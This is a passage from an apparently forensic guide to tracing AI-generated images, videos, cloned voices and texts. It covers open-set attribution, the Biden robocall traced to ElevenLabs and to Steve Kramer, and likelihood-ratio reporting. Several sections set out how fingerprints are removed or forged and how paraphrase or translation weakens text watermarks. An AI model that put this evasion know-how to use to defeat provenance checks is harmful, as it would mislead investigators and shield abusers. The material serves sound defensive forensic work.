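Some of these figures are rough because they come from only one or two splits. Midjourney 6 was hidden while its successor, Midjourney 7, was among the known generators, which may explain its result. The network also assigned DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 to known generators with high confidence. A high confidence score therefore does not show that the true generator was among the candidates.

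Fine-tunes cause the most predictable errors, because the network assigns them to a known relative with high confidence. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of models, many of them fine-tunes, and no test collection contains more than a small fraction of them. Unless the examiner has also tested the relatives, the safest wording for a match to SDXL is "SDXL or a model derived from it". *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (2026) treats telling such relatives apart as a distinct task and provides a set of images for measuring it. Its examples include Juggernaut XL and RealVis XL, both derived from SDXL.

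In *Face-trace*, Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026) found a similar weakness with generated faces. Their system could identify ten generators and named the right one for 96.7 per cent of their pictures. They then set a threshold meant to reject about 5 per cent of pictures from those generators and added faces from ten generators outside that set. The system rejected only 48 per cent of the added faces and attributed the rest to generators that had not made them.

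### Grouping pictures from an unknown generator

When no known generator fits, an examiner can still check whether several pictures came from the same source. Face-trace groups the pictures it has rejected by the similarity of their traces. It found ten groups among the rejected faces, matching the number of hidden generators. The groups' purity, the share of pictures that came from the main generator in their group, was 87.7 per cent. Face-trace split the pictures from DALL-E 1 into two groups and put those from Nvidia's Sana and Tencent's Hunyuan into one.

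Infantino and colleagues also simulated pictures arriving over time, as they might during an investigation. The system started with groups for seven unknown generators and correctly created new groups for three more. At the end, 99.2 per cent of the grouped pictures came from the main generator in their group.

Suppose pupils at three schools report fake pictures, and the examiner finds that the pictures' statistical traces all fall into one group. This suggests that their makers used the same tool or closely related ones. The police then have a reason to compare payment records and chat messages between the schools, but the match does not show that one person made all the pictures, since thousands of customers may use the same nudify site.

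Grouping works much less well on altered pictures. Infantino and colleagues tested it on copies altered by random changes such as compression, cropping or blurring. Purity fell from 89 per cent for untouched pictures to 47 per cent after one change, 42 per cent after two and 29 per cent after three. With ten generators, random grouping would give a purity of a little over 10 per cent.

### Pictures recompressed by social platforms

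Social networks resize and recompress uploads, so a picture from one has usually been altered several times. Li and colleagues tested their retrieval method on pictures compressed at JPEG quality 70, a fairly strong setting. At best, it identified the correct generator out of ten for 50 per cent of these pictures, compared with 85 per cent for unaltered ones.

Training on altered pictures can help. Livne and colleagues trained a second version of their network on clean pictures and on compressed, blurred and resized copies. It named the source of 98.0 per cent of clean pictures, slightly fewer than the original version, and its accuracy declined only gradually as the alterations grew stronger, with heavy blur the hardest. This version relied more on coarser detail, which survives compression better. But the researchers applied only one change at a time, and a picture shared between apps may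 have undergone several.

*Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) examines images processed by social platforms, as well as images with artificial compression and noise. It reports that such processing can shift the scores of methods that summarise an image in a single number, which obscures the differences between generators. A threshold that works on original files may therefore give wrong answers on reposts, even if the images look unchanged.

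An examiner should look for the earliest surviving copy before running any test, because a platform's processing can weaken the statistical traces. A file from the operator's output folder is best. If only a repost survives, the examiner can upload harmless pictures from each suspected generator to the same platform, download them and use them as references. Testing the method on these pictures also shows how often it still works after that platform's processing.

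### Removing and forging fingerprints

Operators have reasons to interfere with a fingerprint, and Yao and Juarez measured how well fingerprinting methods resist this. They tested 14 methods on faces from 12 generators. Some attackers knew everything about the examiner's system, some knew only how the method works, and some knew neither. Every alteration had to be too small to notice.

Attackers with full inside knowledge often removed the fingerprint more than 80 per cent of the time. The University of Edinburgh, where both researchers work, reports that simple changes made without that knowledge succeeded just over 50 per cent of the time, and that ordinary compression, resizing or blurring was enough in several cases. A damaged fingerprint is therefore not by itself evidence that somebody tried to hide the source.

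Forging the fingerprint of a chosen generator was harder, but half of the 12 generators were vulnerable. Forgers without access to the examiner's trained system succeeded at most about 26 per cent of the time against any method. This could still matter if a company is blamed for a harmful picture because of a fingerprint alone.

The table gives results for four of the methods. The last four columns show how often interference succeeded when the attacker knew the full system and when the attacker knew only the method.

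| Method | Correct on unaltered pictures | Removal, full knowledge | Removal, method only | Forgery, full knowledge | Forgery, method only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (Wang, 2020) | 98% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 6% |
| Frequency statistics (Giudice, 2021) | 95% | 100% | 93% | 99% | 14% |
| Camera-style residuals (Marra, 2019) | 67% | 100% | 10% | 98% | 1% |
| Distance from real pictures (Song, 2024) | 64% | 91% | 2% | 16% | 0% |

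The two most accurate methods in the table were the easiest to defeat for someone who knew only how they work. The two that resisted better made many more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Yao and Juarez found the same tradeoff between accuracy and resistance to tampering across all 14 methods, and judge that none is ready for forensic use against people who may tamper with the evidence. Keeping a trained system secret may help, but a court may require the examiner to disclose how it works.

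The tests used small pictures, 256 by 256 pixels, from older research models that generate only faces, so the figures may not carry over to the larger pictures that current commercial tools produce. Livne and colleagues did not test their newer method against deliberate interference, so it is unknown whether its high accuracy would hold up.

A fingerprint is still useful when the operator had no reason to interfere with it, for instance in files the operator never expected anybody to see. Yao and Juarez recommend relying on a watermark when a file has a readable one and on fingerprints when it doesn't.

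### Video

A generated video has traces in each frame and in the way the picture changes from one frame to the next. *SAGA* (Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) uses those changes over time to distinguish real videos from generated ones and to identify the generator. It attributes videos at five levels of detail. With labels for only 0.5 per cent of the training videos, it matched a version trained on all the labels, which helps when a generator is new and few examples exist. The paper also reports that the patterns over time looked distinctive even for generators absent from the training data.

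*Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026) presents a method that compares a video with a library of examples, much as LIDA does with pictures. The method needs no training on particular generators, and it can leave unmatched a video that resembles none of the examples, as is usually the case for real videos. The paper describes the attribution of generated videos as still underexplored.

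Video evidence calls for more caution than still pictures because platforms compress videos heavily, and an editor may have joined clips from several generators or placed a generated face on real footage. An examiner can divide the video into shots and test each one, since one answer for the whole file may be true of only a few seconds. Police should use the original file from the operator's computer if they have it, because each upload may remove more of the trace.

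The same problem arises with still images that are only partly synthetic. The image tests in this section used fully generated pictures, whereas a nudify service starts from a real photograph. A classifier with no category for real photographs will assign even an unaltered one to some generator. Before attributing a face swap, an examiner should test the method on face swaps made with the suspected tools, using harmless pictures of consenting adults.

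### A checklist for judging a reported attribution

A report that names a model should let the reader answer these questions:

1. **What exactly does the report name?** "Made by SDXL" is a stronger claim than "made by SDXL or a relative", and most methods support only the weaker one. Neither identifies the website or the customer.
2. **Which copy did the examiner test?** The report should say where the file came from, its size, and any compression, cropping or editing that the examiner knows of.
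3. **Which generators were candidates?** The list should include any model that investigators found on a seized device or in hosting records, and its close relatives.
4. **Could the method answer "none of these"?** If so, the reader needs to know how often it wrongly accepted pictures from generators that it had never seen.
5. **How often does it wrongly name this particular generator?** Overall accuracy can hide a high false positive rate for one model, as with Kandinsky 2.1. A method that is 95 per cent accurate also does not give each answer a 95 per cent chance of being right.
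6. **Were the reference pictures comparable?** They should match the disputed picture in size, subject and compression, and come from the same period, because a provider can change a tool without renaming it.
7. **If the examiner used the camera method, what was the PCE?** Correct matches with a generator scored in the thousands or far higher, even after cropping. A score of 80 against a phone or a generator is weak evidence, particularly if the examiner did not repeat the comparison on the centre of the picture.
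8. **Is part of the picture a real photograph?** If so, the examiner should have tested the method on similar edits.
9. **Could somebody have altered the trace?** The report should say whether anyone has tested the method against deliberate removal and forgery, and how it performed.
10. **Does any independent evidence agree?** A matching model file on the operator's disk, a prompt in a log or a payment to a particular service does not depend on the same statistics.
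11. **Can another examiner repeat the test?** That requires the original file, the reference pictures, the version of the software and the threshold, which the examiner should have chosen before seeing the result.

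## Identifying the system behind a cloned voice or a written text

Examiners can trace synthetic speech with methods much like those they use for pictures. Written text is harder to trace because a page contains far less data than a recording and anyone can retype or reword it.

### How a synthetic voice is built

The input to a voice-cloning system may be typed text or a recording of another person, whose voice the system replaces with the cloned one. Most systems have two main parts. The acoustic model turns the input into a description of the sound, usually a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency from moment to moment. The vocoder turns that description into an audio waveform. Some systems, such as the open-source VITS, do both jobs in a single network.

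If a fake voice was generated from text, the script may survive in an email or a prompt log. If someone spoke the words and software changed the voice, the original recording may still be on somebody's phone.

Examiners try to identify the parts of a voice-cloning system because developers of new systems often reuse existing ones (Klein, 2024, *Research on Audio Deepfake Source Tracing Accepted*). An examiner who recognises a vocoder may therefore learn something about a system that nobody has studied. Klein works for Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection. On an older test collection, Klein's team identified the input type 99.9 per cent of the time, the acoustic model 99.4 per cent and the vocoder 84.6 per cent.

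The components of newer systems are harder to identify. In the 2025 study *Audio Deepfake Source Tracing using Multi-Attribute Open-Set Identification and Verification*, Falez, Marteau and colleagues used speech from 20 systems and gave their classifier five reference recordings for each candidate. Their best version identified the whole system correctly 75 per cent of the time, the acoustic model 71 per cent and the vocoder 64 per cent. Identifying the system by combining the results for the two components was less accurate (69 per cent) than identifying it directly. The components are most useful when the whole system matches nothing in the examiner's library.

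Examiners can also adapt to speech the averaging method used to identify cameras, as Pizarro, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024) did in *Exposing Synthetic Speech*. Their speech fingerprints scored above 0.99 out of 1 in most tests. But Pizarro and colleagues assumed that the recording reached the examiner without loss of quality, which is not true of a phone call.

### Accuracy with new systems and new voices

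*Anchoring the Unknown* (Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for identifying which text-to-speech system made a recording, using 140 systems in 51 languages. The researchers kept 20 of the systems out of training to see whether the method could answer "none of these". It named the right source for 98.2 per cent of recordings when each version of a system counted separately, and for 99.8 per cent when closely related versions were merged. The researchers then set a threshold meant to catch 95 per cent of recordings from unknown systems, so about one in 20 of those recordings would still be attributed to a system that did not make it. At that threshold, the method wrongly rejected 2 per cent of recordings from known systems with related versions merged, and almost 10 per cent without merging.

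These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the training and test recordings of the known systems came from the same collection. *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing* (Firc, Lička and colleagues, 2026) examines the harder task of deciding, from one reference recording, whether the same system made a disputed one. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which might satisfy a court, the paper's basic method found 19 per cent of the true matches on the collection used for training and about 1 per cent on a new collection.

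In *Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing*, Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026) used the same new collection and measured equal error rates of 13 to 30 per cent for familiar systems and 16 to 23 per cent for unfamiliar ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the point where a method misses true matches as often as it reports false ones.

Some related models may be impossible to tell apart. Firc and colleagues trained a classifier specifically to distinguish the large and mini versions of a system named Parler, and it did no better than chance.

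Most of the systems in these collections are open-source, but an operator may well use a commercial one. In *Bridging Attribution and Open-Set Detection using Graph-Augmented Instance Learning in Synthetic Speech*, Akhtar, Girish and colleagues (2026) trained their method without speech from the commercial services ElevenLabs and PlayHT. The accuracy of one version fell from 94 to 77 per cent when the test included speech from those services.

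Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026), in *Understanding the Strengths and Weaknesses of SSL Models*, looked for the causes of such failures by changing one thing at a time. They trained four text-to-speech architectures on recordings of one woman and saved each at nine stages of training. Adding the official version of each architecture gave 40 checkpoints, or sets of model weights. They attributed each test recording to the source of the reference recordings most similar to it. They measured similarity with two pretrained speech networks, so the table has two scores for each condition. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing among four architectures would give about 0.25.

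| Difference between the reference and test recordings | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sentences | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| References from the official version, tests from other training stages | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Tests made with another architecture's vocoder | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Tests from a version adapted to a new speaker | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Same, but the references also include the adapted version | 0.99 | 0.99 |

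The method was much worse at identifying the exact checkpoint, scoring 0.52 and 0.45. Those scores are far above the 0.025 expected from random guessing among 40 checkpoints, but an examiner could not rely on the method to tell one release of a model from the next.

The last two rows matter most for cloned voices. Adapting a model to a new speaker hid its origin, but it was easy to find again once the references included that speaker. An examiner therefore has good reason to make harmless recordings of the same cloned voice with each suspected tool, with the speaker's consent. The experiment covered four open-source architectures and one new speaker, but not the instant cloning that some services offer from a short sample.

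Processing a recording can also hide which system generated it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptible or Not?*, trained a classifier on speech from ten generators. It was right 99.7 per cent of the time on recordings like those it had learned from, and 85.7 per cent on a different collection. One change that listeners generally could not hear made it misclassify 48 per cent of the recordings it had previously classified correctly. Phone networks and messaging apps also alter sound by compressing it with software called a codec. A review of earlier source-tracing research in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness* (2026) found no study that measured accuracy for different codecs and settings.

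### How Pindrop traced the Biden robocall to ElevenLabs

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a pro-Biden campaign. Strangers began ringing her back that evening, and she reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

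At first, investigators had only recordings of the phone call. Bloomberg News got a copy from the attorney general's office and ran it through ElevenLabs' own detector, which put the likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs at 2 per cent (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*). Other detectors identified the recording as a fake but could not identify the tool that made it.

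*Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) describes how the company analysed the robocall's cloned voice. Pindrop removed silence and noise, divided the 39-second clip into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared the traces in them with those of 122 text-to-speech systems. It reported a 99 per cent likelihood that the source was ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". It also concluded that somebody had typed the words rather than spoken them.

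When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned copy of the call through the ElevenLabs detector, the result was 84 per cent. The detector had earlier given the opposite result for a differently prepared file of the same call, and an examiner who relied on that result alone would have wrongly ruled out ElevenLabs.

A person familiar with the matter said ElevenLabs traced the recording to a user and suspended the account. Murphy and colleagues note that customers had to pay by credit card to clone a voice, but it is unclear whether the company gave that information to the authorities.

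### How phone records led to Steve Kramer

Each phone company that handles a call normally records which company or customer passed it on, so investigators can trace the call back even if the caller ID is false. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces illegal calls for the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), found that Lingo Telecom had put a number of these calls onto the public network. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, and its client Steve Kramer, a political consultant.

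The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) dates Life's response to 7 February, 16 days before anybody publicly described making the recording. Life's files also contained emails in which Kramer ordered the calls, supplied the audio and specified which number to display. Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls in all.

The caller ID was misleading. Phone companies can attest that a caller is entitled to use the displayed number, and the FCC alleged in a separate notice that Lingo had given 2,000 of the fake calls the highest level of attestation. That attestation pointed to the woman whose number Kramer had used.

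Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, then came forward as the person who made the recording. In AP's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024), Carpenter said he had believed Kramer worked for the Biden campaign. The FCC found that Kramer had emailed Carpenter a script on the morning of 20 January. Carpenter used ElevenLabs to make two versions and sent them back about 75 minutes later. He received $150 from a Venmo account belonging to Kramer's father.

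Carpenter also told AP that Kramer had advised him to "just delete all the emails". In a sworn statement, he said Kramer had claimed nobody could trace the call because the number was false. Deleting the emails would have achieved little, because Kramer's subpoena response included the script and the finished audio, Life had the instructions for the calls, and Carpenter still had text messages and payment records. Kramer publicly accepted responsibility three days after Carpenter spoke out.

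Pindrop's voice analysis identified the tool as ElevenLabs, and Carpenter's account confirmed this. The phone companies' records identified Kramer. The ElevenLabs account could have led investigators to Carpenter, who made the recording, but he did not order the calls, and Kramer said Carpenter had no idea how Kramer would use the recording.

### The cases against Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a law against misleading caller ID. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. It had to prove that he knowingly displayed a false number to defraud or cause harm, and it could do so without knowing what software had made the voice. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million in a separate settlement.

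New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He admitted at trial that he had arranged the fake Biden robocalls, but said he had wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply, because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not approved. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Better attribution could not have helped the prosecutors, since nobody disputed who had arranged the calls.

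The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer and the three phone companies. The companies settled. Kramer never appeared, so on 21 November 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment against him on all four claims without a contested hearing on the evidence. The judge awarded each voter $7,500 and banned Kramer from running similar calls anywhere in the country. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refused to pay the voters or the FCC.

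### Attributing text by its writing patterns

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) according to probabilities that differ between models. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, 2025) divides attribution methods into those that analyse the finished text and those that rely on a watermark or similar signal from the model's developer.

Methods of the first kind often compare likelihoods. ATLAS, the system in *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), learns how each family of models writes. It then calculates how likely each family would be to produce the disputed text and chooses the family with the highest likelihood.

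Longer texts give stronger evidence of which model wrote them. As a simplified example, suppose that each word of a text is on average 2 per cent more probable under model A than under model B. A 50-word text is then 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, times as probable under A, which is weak evidence. For a 500-word text, the ratio is about 20,000. Real text gives less certainty because the examiner can only estimate each model's word probabilities, and the true source may be neither A nor B.

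*kNNProxy* (2026) reports a test of this approach on four models from around 2023. The approach identified the right model 84 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and most of its errors came from confusing Claude Instant with Llama 2 or PaLM 2. The test included no text from models outside those four.

In casework, editing and translation can make it harder to identify the model behind a text. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) investigates how well a model can still be identified after someone shortens, reformats, partly rewrites or paraphrases its output. It cites evidence that attribution methods do not always work across languages, and that tools for detecting AI-written text can be less accurate on text from an unfamiliar model. If an operator writes a message with one model and translates it with another, the words the victim reads come from the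 second model.

A developer can train a new model on the output of an existing one, its teacher, in a process called distillation. ATLAS correctly identified the known teacher of every distilled model in its tests. This helps detect copying, but it means that a text with the patterns typical of one company's models may have come from another developer's model.

No single accuracy figure applies to texts of every length, language and degree of editing. Before relying on a result, an examiner needs to test the method on texts that match the disputed one in these respects, including some from models that were not in the method's training data.

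### How a text watermark gains strength with length

A provider can also watermark text as the model writes it. In one common design, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each new token, then slightly favours the green tokens. Readers don't notice because the division changes at every step, but a detector with the key can recreate each division and count the green tokens.

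Unmarked text should be about half green. If the text has T tokens and G of them are green, the score is

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

The top of the fraction is the number of extra green tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. The next table assumes that 60 per cent of the tokens in a marked text are green.

| Length in tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | Score z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
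|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 12.5 | 1 | About 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 2 | About 1 in 35 |
| 400 | 240 | 200 | 4 | About 1 in 27,000 |

The watermark is equally strong in all three texts, but the score doubles each time the length quadruples. A detector could not distinguish the 25-token message from ordinary writing, while the 400-token letter would be strong evidence.

Editing reduces the score. If someone rewrites half of the 400-token letter, about 220 tokens will be green and the score falls to 2. A half-rewritten text would have to be 1,600 tokens long to score 4. A full translation replaces every token, so it normally removes this kind of watermark. The mark is also weaker in text that gives the model little choice of words, such as a list of names or a standard legal clause.

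The probability of a chance match is calculated as if each token were an independent test. Tokens in a repeated phrase are not independent, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated sequence only once. The investigator also needs the provider's help, because the provider normally keeps the watermark key secret. An operator who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

### What investigators use instead

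Correctly identifying the model behind a text rarely narrows an investigation much, because hundreds of millions of people use the most popular models, and many others use them through wrapper services without knowing which model is behind them. Text watermarks may not identify the customer either, and Anthropic's does not. Copying and pasting text usually removes any metadata that might have helped, and the messages in fraud and harassment cases are often short, so there is little text to analyze.

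Attribution can still help when investigators have many messages. If other evidence already ties 300 phishing emails to one campaign, investigators can pool the text to make up for each email being short. A change of model partway through might show when the operator switched tools, and therefore which provider to ask about which dates.

For a single message, tracing where it came from is more productive than analyzing its style. A phishing email has a sending account, routing data and usually a link to a website with a registration and a host. If a chatbot provider finds the same 200 words in a stored reply, the match identifies an account and a time, while a matching style identifies at most the model. The Maine warrant for ChatGPT data depended on this kind of text match.

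The text may also be on the operator's device. Researchers found a test phishing email in a computer's memory, for example. Drafts, clipboard histories and a saved conversation can show how somebody arrived at the final wording, including the prompt they used. A message may also contain a sentence that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as an offer to make the email sound more urgent. That is good evidence that the sender pasted from a chatbot, but the police would still need an account or a device to identify the sender.

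## Weighing the traces together

Prompts, payments, files and statistical traces come from different machines, and some are more reliable than others. The investigator puts them in chronological order before judging what they prove together.

### Building one timeline

Each entry needs its original time, the time zone and the name of the record it came from. The investigator converts the times to UTC, the international reference time, and then corrects for clocks that were wrong.

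The simplest way to measure a clock's error is to find an event that two clocks recorded. Suppose a laptop in Britain sent an email at 19:20:05 on 8 June by its own clock, and the mail company received it at 18:13:05 UTC. British summer time is an hour ahead of UTC, so the laptop was about seven minutes fast. If an email from 30 days earlier gives an error of six and a half minutes, the clock was gaining about a second a day, and the investigator can estimate the error on any day in between. A sudden jump in the error means that a person or a program reset the clock. The emails should be unrelated to the disputed events, or the reasoning becomes circular.

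According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of how researchers reason about computer timestamps, Hargreaves and Patterson's 2012 automated method for building timelines assumes that the examined computer's clock is correct. Willassen's 2008 method instead treats each possible clock setting as a hypothesis and checks it against the evidence.

File times also vary in precision. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a review by the US standards institute NIST, notes that the FAT file system, common on memory sticks, records only the date of a file's last access. NTFS, the usual file system on Windows, can record it to within 100 nanoseconds, but only if access tracking is on. Copying a file may change its times or preserve them.

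People also change file times or set a clock wrong to create an alibi. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (2024) warns that altered times can put a timeline out of order, and that researchers have paid this problem little attention. An investigator can guard against such errors by comparing the device's entries with records its user had no access to, such as the email provider's.

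The next table continues the invented case of the forged photograph of a headteacher taking cash. The laptop belongs to Mrs Hale, who shares it with her son and a lodger. On 19 June, police asked the website's host for its records.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June, 18:00:41 | Somebody opens the son's school email on the laptop | Browser history, corrected from 19:07:41 | Recorded |
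| 18:02:12 | Somebody logs in to the image website with Mrs Hale's account | Website's database | Recorded |
| 18:04:49 | The website stores the finished picture | Website's database | Recorded |
| 18:05:03 | The laptop saves a file with the same hash | File's creation time, corrected from 19:12:03 | Recorded |
| 18:01 to 18:07 | No browser history | The entry numbers jump from 5,120 to 5,133 | Missing, probably deleted |
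| 18:05 to 18:40 | Somebody copies the picture to a phone | It was on the laptop, and then a phone posted it | Inferred |
| 18:40 | The picture appears in a parents' group chat | A parent's phone, to the nearest minute | Recorded |
| Before 20 May | No connection logs from the website's host | The host keeps them for 30 days | Missing, expired |

An inferred entry should list the recorded entries it is based on, so that a reader can remove it if one of them turns out to be wrong. "Recorded" means only that a record exists. Somebody may have forged it, or the software may have misread it.

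### Deleted, expired or never recorded

A missing record is evidence only if it should have existed. A provider with zero data retention does not store prompts, and a company may have left a period out of the records it supplied because the police request did not cover it. The investigator therefore asks the record holder what it normally keeps, for how long, and whether the relevant logging was on at the time.

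Routine expiry usually removes everything older than a certain age. The host in the table has complete records for every customer from the last 30 days and none from before that. A gap in the middle of a log needs another explanation, which might be a crash, a computer that was off or a deletion. Other records can help to distinguish them. For example, the website's database shows that somebody was using the site during the six minutes missing from the laptop's browser history.

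Somebody could still have either deleted the history or used a private browsing window, which keeps none. In this example, the browser numbers its entries in sequence, and 12 missing numbers suggest that somebody removed entries. Private browsing would have left no gap in the numbering.

A deletion just after a journalist's email may still be a scheduled clean-up, so the investigator should check whether similar deletions happened in earlier weeks.

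Failing to recover deleted files from a solid-state drive proves very little, since the drive clears them by itself. NIST observes that a file-wiping program may indicate an effort to remove incriminating data, but that people also hide information for privacy. The dates the program was installed and last run are more informative than its presence.

### The likelihood ratio

ENFSI, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, published a guideline on reporting the strength of evidence in 2015. It recommends the likelihood ratio (LR) for all forensic disciplines. For two rival propositions, A and B, the ratio is

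LR = P(findings | A) / P(findings | B)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "if". A ratio of 1 favours neither proposition, and a ratio below 1 favours B. If a host deletes every log after 30 days, an empty log from last year is equally likely whether or not the operator tampered with it, so its ratio is 1. The ratio compares only the two stated propositions, and both may be false.

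To get from the ratio to the probability of a proposition, one also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds before the findings:

odds after the findings = prior odds × LR

Examiners normally report only the ratio because the prior odds depend on the rest of the case. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, warns against the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of treating the probability of the findings if a proposition is true as the probability that the proposition is true.

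### Two invented examples

The first example uses one real figure, the 98.9 per cent accuracy that Livne and colleagues reported for their image classifier. Suppose that a classifier labels 98.9 per cent of model X's pictures as X, but also 70 per cent of the pictures from X's five fine-tunes. Suppose also that the operator was equally likely to have used any of the six models.

With 1,000 pictures from each model, the classifier would label 989 + 5 × 700 = 4,489 as X, and X would have made only 989 of them. The chance that X itself made a picture with that label is

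0.989 / (0.989 + 5 × 0.70) = 0.989 / 4.489, or about 22 per cent.

An expert who told a court that there was a 98.9 per cent chance that X made the picture would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy, because 98.9 per cent is how often the classifier correctly labels X's pictures. It gives the same label to 70 per cent of pictures from one of X's fine-tunes. The likelihood ratio for X against that fine-tune is therefore 0.989 / 0.70, or about 1.4, so the label hardly separates them. The ratio is 989 against an unrelated model that the classifier mistakes for X once in 1,000 pictures. The label is good evidence that X or one of its relatives made the picture, but it barely helps to show which one.

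The answer also assumes that people use all six models equally often. If they used X ten times as often as each fine-tune, the chance would rise to about 74 per cent.

In the second example, one of a website's 10,001 accounts made a picture, so the prior odds for any particular account are 1 to 10,000. Police know that the person who made the picture was in a certain town. The login records place the suspect's account there, which would be true of one in 100 innocent accounts, a likelihood ratio of 100. The website's visitor statistics also place the account there, which would be true of one in 50 innocent accounts, a likelihood ratio of 50.

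If the two findings are independent, the odds are 1/10,000 × 100 × 50 = 0.5, or 1 to 2, a probability of about 33 per cent. About two innocent accounts would match on both counts. But visitor-statistics tools often infer the town from the same network address that appears in the login records. If so, the second finding only repeats the first, and the odds fall to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 per cent. About 100 innocent accounts would then match.

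Even with a combined ratio of 5,000 and independent findings, the account is probably the wrong one. Similar double-counting can occur with two classifiers trained on the same pictures, or with a company name that appears in both a site's footer and its terms of service. A card payment and a thumbnail on a seized laptop are much closer to independent, because different systems created them. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to combine findings only when they are competent to judge how the findings depend on one another.

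### Rival explanations

The choice of proposition B matters as much as the arithmetic. ENFSI cautions that "he has nothing to do with it" may produce the largest ratio without being the most relevant alternative. If Mrs Hale agrees that the account is hers but denies making the picture, evidence that the account is hers does not help settle the dispute. The examiner needs to compare the proposition that she used the account with the proposition that somebody else did.

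NIST illustrates the point with the serial killer known as BTK, who sent police in Kansas a message on a removable disk. A deleted document on the disk contained the name Dennis and the name of an organisation whose president was Dennis Rader. But an earlier owner of the disk could have written the document, or the killer could have copied somebody else's file. DNA from a hospital specimen of Rader's daughter helped solve the case.

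The next table lists six explanations to test in an AI misuse case. The last column gives the next best evidence when the operator has deleted the main record or it has expired.

| Rival explanation | Record that would settle it | Next best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody borrowed or hacked the account | Provider's login log, with the device and network address of each session | Password-reset emails, and activity on the owner's other devices |
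| A thief used the access key | Provider's request log for that key, with source addresses | A copy of the key in public code from before the requests |
| Somebody planted the files, or an earlier owner left them | The device's download, USB and remote-access history | Purchase date, and the pattern of file times |
| Somebody forged the watermark or metadata | Provider's stored copy or summary of the original output | Traces in the pixels that fit a different model |
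| Unrelated sites shared a server | Host's customer account for each site | Shared payment accounts or sign-in registrations |
| Somebody made the item elsewhere and reposted it | Generation log of the service that supposedly made it | An earlier upload on another platform |

These records can still leave a closely related explanation open. A login from the owner's usual laptop and address makes a distant hacker less likely, but not a lodger in the next room. Someone could also have controlled the laptop remotely, so the investigator would need the remote-access history too.

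Planted files often differ from files that accumulated through use. An operator who made 500 pictures over two months would normally leave creation times scattered across those months, with matching program logs and command histories. If all 500 arrived from a USB drive within a minute and no image program ever ran, the owner may have copied a collection, or somebody else may have planted it. Either way, the evidence that the owner generated them on that computer is weak.

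The examiner's own software can also introduce errors. NIST gives the example of a faulty tool that reports one web search for "how to murder your wife" as 75 searches. Using a second tool or checking the underlying data can reveal such a mistake.

### What forensic guidance requires

ENFSI asks examiners to write down, before they start, which findings they might get and how probable each would be under both propositions. This makes it harder to adjust their expectations to fit the result. They can then report the likelihood ratio as a number, in words or both. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute has used likelihood ratios throughout its work since 2010.

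The same verbal term can stand for different likelihood ratios. In ENFSI's example scale, "much more probable" means a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, while in England and Wales it means one between 100 and 1,000. A report should therefore include the whole scale its author used.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI's example scale | Forensic Science Regulator's scale |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 to 10 | Slightly more probable | Slightly more probable |
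| 10 to 100 | More probable | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Appreciably more probable | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Much more probable | Very much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Far more probable | No term |

The Forensic Science Regulator prefers a calculated number when good data exist. With limited data, the examiner gives only the order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times". An examiner whose opinion is based on experience alone has to say so, and nobody should convert the wording of that opinion back into a number. The guidance also discourages the phrase "consistent with" where the defence has offered no account, because the same findings may be consistent with the opposite explanation.

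In *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), SWGDE, a working group of digital evidence practitioners, rules out numerical probabilities that lack a proper scientific foundation. It also wants the report to state the method's limitations and a second trained person to review it. It recommends examining a series of pictures of the same subject where possible, because an alteration to a single picture may be undetectable. Examiners should not receive irrelevant information that might bias them, such as a suspect's criminal record.

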